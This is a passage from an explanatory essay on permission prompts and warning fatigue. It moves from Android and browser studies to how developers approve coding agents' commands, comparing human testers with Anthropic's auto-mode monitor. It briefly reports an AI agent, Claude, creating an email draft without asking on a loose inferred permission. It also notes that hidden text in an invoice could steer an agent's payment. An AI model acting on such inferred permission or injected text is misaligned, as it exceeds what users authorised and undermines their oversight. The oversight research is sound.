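Wijesekera and colleagues asked about individual requests instead. They showed 36 people a total of 423 screenshots, told them which resource the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have blocked the access if given the choice. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of the requests (35 per cent), and 30 of them would have blocked at least one. For 53 per cent of the requests they wanted to block, they thought the app didn't need the access for what it was doing. For about a third, they objected because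 the information was private.

Participants stated these wishes afterwards, when blocking a request couldn't stop an app from working. The phones ran Android 4.1.1, which had no run-time prompts, so participants couldn't refuse requests at the time.

In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (2021), Cao, Xia and colleagues from the University of Toronto and Google recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and territories to use a monitoring app on their own phones for 30 days. The app recorded each time a participant allowed or denied a permission, and sometimes followed up with a short survey. Most of the data dates from November 2019 to May 2020, and the phones ran Android 6 to 10, which all had run-time prompts.

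Participants denied permission in 16.7 per cent of 36,152 decisions. About 8 per cent of those decisions were changes made in the Settings menu, and 40 per cent of those changes withdrew an earlier grant. Excluding the Settings changes, people probably refused a little under 15 per cent of prompts.

This is less than half the rate in the screenshot study, but the two figures measure different things. A person who refuses a real prompt may lose a feature, and Android's prompts mostly appear when an app first needs a permission. The screenshots also covered later uses, including some while the app ran in the background.

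The refusal rate depended on which permission the app requested. People refused 30 per cent of requests for the microphone and 25 per cent for the calendar, but only 15 per cent for location and 12 per cent for storage. The rate also varied by place, from 12 per cent in the United States to about 33 per cent in Hong Kong, although Hong Kong had only 73 participants.

The reasons people gave were mostly practical. The table shows the three most common reasons for each answer.

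| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals | Reason for allowing | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can allow it later if I change my mind | 27% | I want to use a feature that needs it | 37% |
| I don't use the feature it is for | 25% | The app won't work otherwise | 25% |
| The app shouldn't need it | 23% | I trust the developer | 23% |

Fewer people said they had just wanted the permission screen to go away, though they may have underreported this because it is embarrassing to admit. The results closely matched those of an American study of 157 people three years earlier, from which Cao and colleagues took their questions. That study found a refusal rate of 16 per cent and the same leading reasons. The agreement suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to one sample, but both studies relied on people willing to let researchers monitor their phones, so those who care most about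 privacy may have stayed away. Another 2,207 people joined the larger study but left before the 30 days were over.

People may also approve a request reluctantly. After 24 per cent of approvals, participants said they would have preferred to give the permission temporarily. On phones with Android 10, two-thirds of those who granted location access allowed it only while they were using the app. Android 11 added one-time grants for location, the microphone and the camera. If a prompt offers only "Allow" and "Deny", a person who wants to allow something once must either grant more than they want to or refuse.

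Notifications are the clearest case in which most people don't grant permission. Websites need the user's permission, requested through the browser, to send them. *"Shhh...be quiet!"* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) reports that these requests make up 74 per cent of all permission prompts in Chrome. Users granted 12 per cent of them on desktop computers and 23 per cent on Android.

The remainder weren't all deliberate refusals. Google's *Adding notification permission data to the Chrome User Experience Report* lists four outcomes for a notification prompt, which the user can accept, deny, dismiss or ignore. Notifications stay off whether the user firmly objects to the prompt or never notices it, so reading it is less important than reading a prompt about an agent's payment.

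Chrome later made some of these prompts less intrusive. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version that showed a quiet prompt if the site was among the 5 per cent with the lowest grant rates, or if the user had denied three prompts in a row within 28 days. Users could also choose quiet prompts in their settings. The average denial rate fell by 30 per cent and the average grant rate by only 5 per cent. Many users no longer had to press a button to keep notifications off, so the lower denial rate doesn't mean that they had become less careful.

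### Warnings that most people obey

Unlike a permission prompt, a browser warning advises the user against continuing. People's responses to it still show whether they will give up what they were doing when software interrupts them.

In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt collected data on 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share statistics. Some warnings concerned sites on Google's list of malware and phishing pages. Others appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's security certificate, which can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection but often means the site's owner has made a mistake. The table shows how many people continued past the warnings and how many clicks that took.

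| Warning | Share of warnings users clicked past | Clicks needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware or phishing | About a tenth | 1 |
| Chrome, malware or phishing | Just under a quarter | 2 |
| Firefox, certificate | 33.0% | 3 |
| Chrome, certificate | 70.2% | 1 |

These results contradict the claim that users ignore all warnings. Most people turned back in three of the four rows, and even the least effective warning stopped almost 30 per cent of attempts to continue.

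Adding clicks to a warning does not reliably make people more careful. Firefox's certificate warning took more clicks to bypass than Chrome's, and more people obeyed it. For malware and phishing, however, people more often obeyed the browser warnings that took fewer clicks.

The design of the certificate warnings probably accounts for only part of the large gap between Firefox and Chrome. Firefox remembered a user's exception by default and didn't repeat the warning for the same certificate on the same site, while Chrome repeated it on every visit. A person who used an office website with a faulty certificate every day might therefore add one case to Firefox's figures and dozens to Chrome's. Chrome users may also have seen more malware warnings on sites they knew, because Chrome blocked a whole page if it loaded a single item from a listed address, while Firefox blocked only the item and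 showed no warning.

Some of those who continued appear to have paid attention to the warning. A fifth of the people who continued past Firefox's certificate warning also changed one of its default options, which they could hardly have done without looking at the dialog. In Chrome, the share who continued varied with the type of certificate error, which the warning described in its first paragraph.

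Akhawe and Felt report that people bypassed warnings more often in earlier laboratory studies. In two of them, 55 and 80 per cent of participants continued to their bank's website despite certificate warnings similar to the Firefox one, which had a 33 per cent bypass rate in the field. In the second study, more than 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In a third study, which used a different browser, 53 per cent of all participants continued, but only 36 per cent of those who had entered their own bank passwords did. People seem to take more care when their own accounts are at risk, so experiments with invented passwords or money may underestimate how careful they are.

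In the 2013 data, users with more technical skill appeared to ignore warnings more often, so skill wasn't an obvious remedy. The researchers inferred skill partly from whether people used early test versions of a browser, which is a rough measure. Skilled users may be better at recognising false alarms, or they may be overconfident.

### Whether the request fits the task

The clearest finding shared by the Android studies is that it matters whether people expect a request. In follow-up surveys by Cao and colleagues, people had refused 12.2 per cent of the requests they said they expected and 26.9 per cent of those they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of permission and for differences between people and apps. This is an association, not an experimental result, but it fits the explanations people gave in both Android studies.

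People can overestimate how many permissions an app will request. Participants installing an app selected the permissions they thought it would need. For the six most requested permission types, people expected a permission that the app didn't request in 68 to 83 per cent of the cases compared. People who assume that apps request almost every permission won't be surprised by an excessive request.

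People's permission decisions also depend on context. Wijesekera and colleagues found that participants wanted to block 29 per cent of requests from apps with some visible sign of activity, but 43 per cent from apps running unseen. When the same person judged the same app and permission twice, the two judgements matched only 51 per cent of the time. The match rose to 84 per cent when the app was equally visible both times. This is a serious problem for any permission that an AI agent keeps after its first task, because the user's first answer may not predict what they would say later.

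Asking the user every time isn't practical either. The phones in that study recorded more than 100,000 requests per person per day. Even for the 12 permissions that earlier researchers considered sensitive enough for a run-time prompt, apps made a request roughly every 20 seconds.

As with Siri, an agent's request to make a payment the user didn't ask for should surprise them, but a wrong account number in a payment they did ask for may not. Surprise seems to be what most often leads people to refuse, so they may approve the payment with the wrong account number, where refusing would be most valuable.

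### What a refusal costs

Under Android's old system, people who refused permissions had to do without the app. With run-time prompts, they lost less by refusing, since they could deny access to the microphone and still use the rest of the app. The most common reason for refusing was that they could change their minds later. People lose even less by refusing notifications, because most websites work just as well without them, and Chrome users refuse this type of request most often.

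An agent's prompts are often among the more inconvenient to refuse. If a person refuses a payment, for example, the invoice remains unpaid and they may have to finish the job themselves. Objecting would be easier if they could correct the payee in the prompt and continue, or refuse one step without stopping the whole task.

### How often the alarm is false

People have good reason to trust malware and phishing warnings, because nearly every site on Google's list is dangerous. Certificate warnings are much less reliable, and a person who has seen the same harmless warning on a familiar site may be right to continue. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings when they saw them more often.

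The 70.2 per cent figure counts everyone who continued past Chrome's certificate warning, whether or not there was an attack, so it resembles an approval rate. It can't give a catch rate, which would require knowing which connections were under attack and how many people turned back from those. The Android refusal rates have the same limitation, because the researchers couldn't say which requests people should have refused.

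A reliable agent's prompts would mostly be false alarms too, so its users may come to pay them less attention.

### Whether the text names a consequence

Felt and colleagues thought Android's wording was part of the problem. It named resources, such as "full Internet access", so users had to work out what could go wrong. The researchers recommended naming the risk instead, for example by telling users that the app could use their data plan, and hiding permissions that carried no clear risk. They based these proposals on the mistakes people made and hadn't tested new wording.

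In the 30-day study, people refused 7.1 per cent of requests that came with an explanation from the app and 15.4 per cent of those that didn't. Some of this difference may come from how the study counted refusals. Many apps showed the explanation in a box of their own before Android's prompt. If a user pressed "Not now" in that box and never saw the official prompt, the monitoring app recorded no refusal.

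Cao and colleagues found 540 of these early refusals among the English messages, but left them out of the refusal rates because only 15 per cent of apps showed explanations. This omission lowers the refusal rate for explained requests but not for unexplained ones. They also recorded 1,804 explanations that preceded an official decision. If each of these led to one decision and each early refusal counts as another, people refused about 28 per cent of explained requests, which is higher than the rate for unexplained ones. This calculation is rough, because the same app may have shown a person the same message several times, but it means the study can't establish that explanations make people more likely to agree.

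Even if explanations increase approval, that wouldn't make the approvals better informed. App developers write the explanations and usually want the user to say yes. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant share of the explanations gave an incorrect purpose.

An agent can cause the same problem if it writes the reason for its own request. "Pay your electricity bill" sounds convincing whether or not the account belongs to the electricity company. For an AppFunction, Android could show the payee and amount from the payment call, which don't depend on the agent's description. They also show the user what clicking Allow will do, which most of Android's old permission labels left out.

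## Why repeated prompts lose their effect, and which designs restore attention

Even a clearly worded prompt loses some of its effect once people have seen it many times. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in slides for *How to Ask for Permission*, cite a 2010 study in which 95 per cent of participants consented to fake User Account Control dialogs. That figure doesn't show why they consented. They may have stopped noticing such dialogs, wanted to get on with their work, learned to expect no harm, or been unable to tell that the dialogs were fake. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with the others.

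### Four causes of a quick approval

People habituate to warnings without deciding to. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a theory from 1970. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. The next time, they unconsciously compare the warning with the model, and if the two match, they rely on the model and look less closely. A warning that looks new doesn't match, so people look closely again. The model also fades if no warning appears for a while, so attention partly recovers.

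People also dismiss prompts deliberately, to save time. Eargle (2017) points out in a dissertation that security tasks take time and distract people from their main work. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues write in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that people may pick the same option every time if it lets them carry on, and that even experts dismiss warnings they understand because they find them unimportant. Dismissing a warning may be the right choice if the risk is small enough.

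People also learn from what happens after they click Allow. If an agent's first hundred prompts were harmless, they can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. This trust depends on outcomes, so one bad payment could destroy it. People can habituate to a prompt, by contrast, without ever finding out whether they should have refused it.

Some people read a prompt carefully and still can't judge the request. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues describe an earlier project in which they redesigned several security warnings. People responded better to the new versions but were no better at telling high risks from low ones.

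### Brain activity and eye movements

All four causes can produce the same click, so some researchers have measured attention directly. *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2014) used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply as people saw the same images again, and fell further for security warnings than for ordinary software. The researchers concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found a sharp drop in this activity by the second exposure.

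To test whether attention returns after a break, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people once a day for five days. Each day, participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the warnings among them were. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day in the same form. Another twenty appeared four times a day with a different change each time: a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. An eye tracker counted how often participants' eyes paused on each image.

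The average number of pauses fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. It dropped by about 0.25 with each repeat, or roughly 0.76 over a day's three repeats. By the next day's first viewing it had risen by about 0.37, so a day away restored about half of the loss. Recovery in the brain scans was significant on days two to four but not on day five. Participants' attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly but didn't recover any better between days.

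The participants saw 160 warnings a day while lying in a scanner, so these results are a poor guide to how quickly people habituate to warnings in ordinary life.

### Three weeks of app warnings

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used their own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from a store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions, which sometimes included a dangerous one, such as permission to delete the user's photos or charge purchases to their credit card. The researchers had told the students not to install such apps, tested whether they knew the dangerous permissions, and warned them that they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many of these apps.

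The students saw an average of 4.7 permission lists a day. The list always looked the same for some students, while for the rest its appearance changed every time, using 16 variations that included animations. The researchers knew which apps the students should refuse, so they could measure how often the students refused them, which researchers could not do in the field studies of Android and Chrome.

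| Appearance of the warning | Catch rate at the start | Catch rate after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same (55 students) | 87% | 55% |
| Changing (47 students) | 87% | 76% |

The students had passed the test, and in a survey at the end they rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6.0 out of 7, against 2.0 for the safe ones, so inability to judge the request doesn't explain the decline. Trust is a more plausible explanation, because none of the apps did any harm and students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Habituation to a fixed appearance best explains why the students who saw changing warnings ended 21 percentage points ahead of the other group. Trust can't easily explain that gap, since the apps were equally harmless for both groups. The 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings could come from trust, a wish to save time, slower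 habituation or a mixture of these.

A break from warnings helped here too. The odds of a correct refusal were about 2.2 times as high when a warning came after at least a day without one, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

Changing a prompt's appearance therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it, and the experiment can't show what happens after three weeks. Users may also find it harder to recognise a fake prompt if the genuine one keeps changing, an effect the researchers didn't measure.

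### Carry-over from ordinary notifications

People may be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it resembles something they see all the time. In a 2012 laboratory study by Krol and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, 81 per cent of participants ignored a download warning. Of these, 56 per cent blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general.

*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this carry-over on 600 people recruited online. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into animated and photographic versions. After each picture, they had to click "continue" on a notice about their score. Each person also saw one apparent browser security warning, after either the first picture or the fifteenth.

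Of the warnings, a request for the user's location looked most like the score notice. About 25 per cent of people allowed it when it came first, and about 46 per cent when it came after 14 score notices (both calculated from the odds in the paper). People also responded about a second faster after the notices. For a request to install a browser extension, which looked somewhat less like the notice, the share rose from about 25 to 39 per cent, but this increase could be due to chance. The researchers found no reliable change in the acceptance rates for two messages that looked quite different from the notice, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

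Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning reacted at about the same speed whether it came early or late. But the four warnings also differed in the action they required, so appearance alone may not explain the results. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), describes two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which a distinct appearance or a different way of responding reduced the carry-over.

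This is a problem for AI agents, which send routine messages as well as permission prompts. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of about 40,000 Android users, who already received an average of 26 notifications a day. If an agent uses the same box and button to report a finished task and to request a payment, its users may be habituated to the payment prompt before they first see it. Apple's and Microsoft's design guidelines encourage this resemblance by favouring a consistent look across apps.

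### Making people look at the right words

A new appearance draws attention to the whole prompt, whereas Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried to direct attention to the one line that mattered, the publisher's name. They paid people to review online games, including one on a site the researchers secretly controlled. This site seemed to require Microsoft's Silverlight plugin, and for some participants the installation dialog named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft".

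The researchers compared an ordinary dialog with several attention devices, five of which held up the installation until the user had done something.

| Device | What the user had to do before installing |
|---|---|
| Moving highlight | Wait two seconds while a yellow highlight spread to the publisher's name |
| Gradual reveal | Wait four seconds while the name appeared |
| Swipe | Move the mouse across the name |
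| Typing | Type the name |
| Request | Click OK on a small message asking them to look at the name |

These devices appeared only when the user moved the mouse over the install button, so refusing took no extra effort. The researchers' preferred devices cut the share of people who chose the riskier option by up to half. They had similar effects in a second, smaller experiment, in which a game requested access to all the user's files.

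A third experiment tested whether the devices still worked after repetition. Participants answered the same dialog many times and could ignore the line that the devices highlighted. That line then changed to include information they needed to answer correctly. People shown the preferred devices were two to three times as likely to notice the change the first time it appeared, so the benefit survived heavy repetition, at least within one session. But Vance and colleagues report that only 14 per cent of users noticed the change immediately. If that figure refers to the ordinary dialog, most people would still have missed the change at first, even with the best device.

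According to Vance and colleagues' summary, the follow-up study *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) compared four frequencies of exposure and found that the share of people who noticed the change immediately fell to about a third when the dialog was shown more often. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether a design would still work after months of daily use.

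For an agent's payment, the typing technique could require the user to enter the last four digits of the payee's account number. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected typing to be "quite annoying" and thought it might suit decisions where a mistake would be especially serious. Typing makes people look at the number, but they still need something to compare it with, such as the account they paid last month. Designers would also have to adapt these techniques to phones, which have no mouse pointer to trigger them.

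### Choosing when to prompt

Showing fewer prompts tackles several causes at once. People have less opportunity to habituate, lose less time and see fewer false alarms. Felt, Egelman and colleagues proposed guidelines in 2012 to help designers choose how a system should grant each permission. In outline, a designer can apply them in this order:

1. If the possible harm is small or the user can reverse it, grant the permission automatically.
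2. If not, look for something the user already does that shows they want the action, and treat that as permission.
3. Prompt the user only if neither method works.

In a preliminary evaluation on a smartphone platform, the same researchers found that the guidelines would reduce the number of warnings. Apple's risk-based confirmation for Siri uses similar logic, but it also depends on the current state of the system.

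In the invoice errand, the agent could save the copy under the first step, but the payment needs a prompt unless the person does something that shows they want this particular payment. Searching the mailbox is harder to classify. The person can't undo it, and the harm could be large if the mailbox contains medical or legal letters.

Automatic grants also depend on people noticing mistakes. People can't undo a file change they don't know the agent made, so a system that prompts less needs a log they can easily check.

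### Permission inferred from a user's action

The second step of the procedure relies on "user-driven access control", an idea Roesner and colleagues developed in 2012. An app that needs the camera includes a camera button controlled by the operating system. When the user presses the button, the system gives the app access to the camera for that purpose. It doesn't need a prompt because the press already shows what the user wants. The system has to ensure that the app can't disguise the button or press it itself. File pickers work similarly. When the user chooses a document, the app gets access to that document and no others.

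In lecture slides, Roesner (2014) contrasts building systems that better match users' expectations with educating users and improving interfaces. Inferring permission from a click is an example of the first approach. It takes no extra time and adds no prompt for people to habituate to.

An AI agent weakens this method because the user no longer presses the buttons. Pressing a camera button shows which resource the user wants and when. A user who types "find the invoice and pay it" hasn't specified the message, the payee or the amount. Software has to infer what the user has permitted, and if a language model does this after reading the invoice, hidden text may influence the answer. When Claude created the email draft without asking, it explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request, which shows how loose such an inference can be.

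An agent that operates the screen could also press the system's camera button, so the system would need to distinguish the agent's clicks from the person's. This is easier if the agent works in a separate session, as on Windows.

Parts of the method still work. A person could pick the invoice and hand it to the agent, which would then need no access to the mailbox, but they would have to do the searching they wanted to delegate. Or the agent could fill in the payment and leave the person to press "Pay" on the bank's own page. That press would authorise one specific payment, although people who do it often may habituate to the page as they do to a prompt.

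### The cost of reading

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why people might skip prompts on purpose. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day, three of which are irreversible, and a person needs 10 seconds to read each prompt. One irreversible action every 25 working days is harmful, and the person catches it if they read the prompt.

| | Prompt before every action | Prompt only before irreversible actions |
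|---|---|---|
| Prompts a day | 40 | 3 |
| Reading time a day | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Prompts read for each harmful action caught | 1,000 | 75 |
| Reading time for each harmful action caught | 2 hours 47 minutes | 12 minutes 30 seconds |

With a prompt before every action, the person spends nearly three hours reading for each harmful action they catch. That is worthwhile if the action would have emptied their bank account, but probably not if it would have sent a colleague the wrong attachment. With three prompts a day, they could spend a minute on each and still cut their reading time by more than half.

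The saving depends on how many actions count as irreversible. If reading private messages counts, the three prompts could become 20, which would take 3 minutes 20 seconds a day. The calculation excludes the time people need to get back to work after each interruption.

Its most generous assumption is that anyone who reads a prompt will catch the harmful action every time. It also assumes that people keep reading. In the app store experiment, students saw fewer than five unchanging permission lists a day and knew exactly what to look for, but after three weeks they were missing 45 per cent of the dangerous requests.

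## Developers approving coding agents

Programmers were the first people to answer AI agents' permission prompts in large numbers. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. A single command can delete a folder, install software or send data to a stranger. Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, so Anthropic has records of how people answer. Anthropic also paid for an experiment that showed every participant one dangerous request, which measured how often people caught it.

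### Approved prompts, rejected plans and skipped prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent, which means the refusal rate had more than halved.

People may have become less careful, but newer models may also make fewer requests that anyone would want to refuse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone, so the people answering the prompts changed too.

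Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans. A plan is easier to object to than a command, because work hasn't begun and the developer probably has opinions about what the plan describes. But many users who reject a plan may just want the work done differently, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch.

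Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of prompts they see by writing allow rules, which approve a kind of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for Bash, a program that runs typed commands. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any command, and another 43 per cent have rules such as one approving everything run with Python. A Python rule is nearly as broad as allowing any command, because a short Python program can delete files too.

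Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half of them did.

Other users skip the rules. According to the same report, 62 per cent had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for Bash or used the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in that mode. The 97 per cent approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, so a developer who bypasses them all doesn't affect it, even though nobody is approving what their agent does.

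Experienced users rely on automatic approval more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 per cent. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that experienced users hadn't necessarily given up oversight, because they also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9 per cent.

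It is plausible that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble, but most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by complaints that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, at 17 per cent. Interrupting also comes too late if a command has already deleted the only copy of a file.

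### Why a perfect reviewer could also approve 97 per cent

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't establish it. If 30 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent of them, and so does a developer who refuses 30 safe prompts and approves every dangerous one.

| How the developer refuses | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
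|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and refuses only what is dangerous | 30 | 97% | 100% |
| Clicks at random | About 1 | 97% | About 3% |
| Refuses safe requests that seem clumsy and misses the dangerous ones | 0 | 97% | 0% |

More generally, let *s* be the share of requests that are safe, *a* the share of safe requests a person approves, and *c* the person's catch rate. Then:

approval rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)

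When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how people treat safe ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

The share of Claude Code's actions that are irreversible is unknown but probably small. Anthropic used Claude to assess nearly a million agent actions on the service through which other companies use its models, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible.

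People also don't always agree on which requests are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which the paper calls moderate. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

A developer could therefore have a high catch rate by one reviewer's standard and a much lower one by another's. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by planting a request that almost anyone would call dangerous, but the result then applies only to clear cases.

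### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic used this method in the experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the prompt did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which a model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions.

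The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
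|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, 943 would have been blocked, six more than auto mode's 937. Human review would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If they had refused 13.6 per cent of them, as they did overall, they would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands auto mode missed were also harder than average for people to recognise, which would reduce the protection gained from using both checks.

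Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This decline looks like permission fatigue. However, fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands, because about 83 per cent did so even when the command came early. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and about 874 would still have got through.

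Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If the vendor didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts beforehand may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

The students in the app store experiment did far better, with a catch rate of 55 per cent even after three weeks. They knew which permissions were dangerous and had course credit at stake. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that people need to know what to look for and have a reason to look. Showing them fewer prompts might not help much unless they have both.

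### How much the experiment's setting matters

Anthropic published these results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. That is a good reason to replicate the results, but not to dismiss the counts. An outside vendor recorded the answers, whether someone approved a prompt leaves little room for interpretation, and the published totals are consistent with one another.

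The 89 per cent is harder to judge than the 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands, so readers can't tell how closely they resembled the ones auto mode was built to block. It also doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the testers or auto mode refused. A reviewer who refused every command would catch 100 per cent of the harmful ones. That is unlikely to explain the 89 per cent, because auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier tests.

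Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that it would have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have found it harder to tell what a command would destroy. A developer would probably recognise the folder in their own project that holds the only copy of a client's data. This makes 13.6 per cent an unreliable estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands in their own projects, though this matters less for commands that would be dangerous in any project.

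The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Developers may take more care with their own machines, as people did with their own bank passwords in a study of browser warnings. Some testers may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing serious could happen in a test environment. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

Low stakes are therefore a reason to doubt the exact human catch rate, but people with something at stake would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode's 89 per cent.

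It is also unclear how well the testers could read commands. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption on its chart, which Willison reproduces. If some rarely used a command line, they may have read the prompt without understanding it. The experiment can't distinguish them from testers who never looked at the prompt. The result is equally bad for an ordinary user either way, but the remedy would differ.

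The low catch rate early in a session counts against the idea that developers review carefully until a long session wears them down. On these figures, limiting the number of prompts in each session would leave most of the problem unsolved. Habituation could still explain the low rate, because people may have arrived already used to clicking through similar prompts, as the studies of carry-over from ordinary notifications would predict.

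Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite the human catch rate of 13.6 per cent. It gave a reason in its earlier report, writing that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. A developer who checks a few changes to a system they are responsible for may well be that careful. The experiment didn't test anyone in that position, so it can't show how well the advice works.

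### What developers say about their own care

Surveys can ask about real work, which the experiment left out, but they rely on accurate self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. The 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions could choose more than one answer.

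| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Many more people say they read carefully than caught the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. The two groups were different, and a careful reader can still misjudge a command, so the gap doesn't prove that people are wrong about how carefully they read. But Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably higher than the 33.6 per cent who admitted it.

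About 77 per cent of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Yet most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding task, which should have fit at least one of these descriptions. This is probably because people can't notice that a request is unusual until they have read some of it. Someone who intends to stop at every deletion may still approve one if they are used to clicking before they read.

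The interviews suggest several reasons why people stop reading permission requests. One developer had grown used to seeing similar requests and stopped caring. Another often approved them without much thought when rushing to finish something. A third complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Some were less attentive because the agent ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can reach, where a quick approval can be sensible.

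In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found little sign that developers who review an agent's code carefully are more careful than others when approving its actions. In August and September 2026, they surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action and asked how often they approved each type without close review. Overall, 64 per cent often did so for at least one type. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among everyone else, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

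About 21 per cent of the developers often approved, without close review, requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, and 36 per cent did the same for access to the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be sensible to approve some of these requests without close review if they are familiar and low in risk.

Wu and colleagues point out that reviewing code and approving an action are different tasks. Code stays on the screen, so the reviewer can come back to it, while an approval comes in the middle of a task and requires the developer to predict an action's effects. Still, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved four of the action types, including destructive commands, without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

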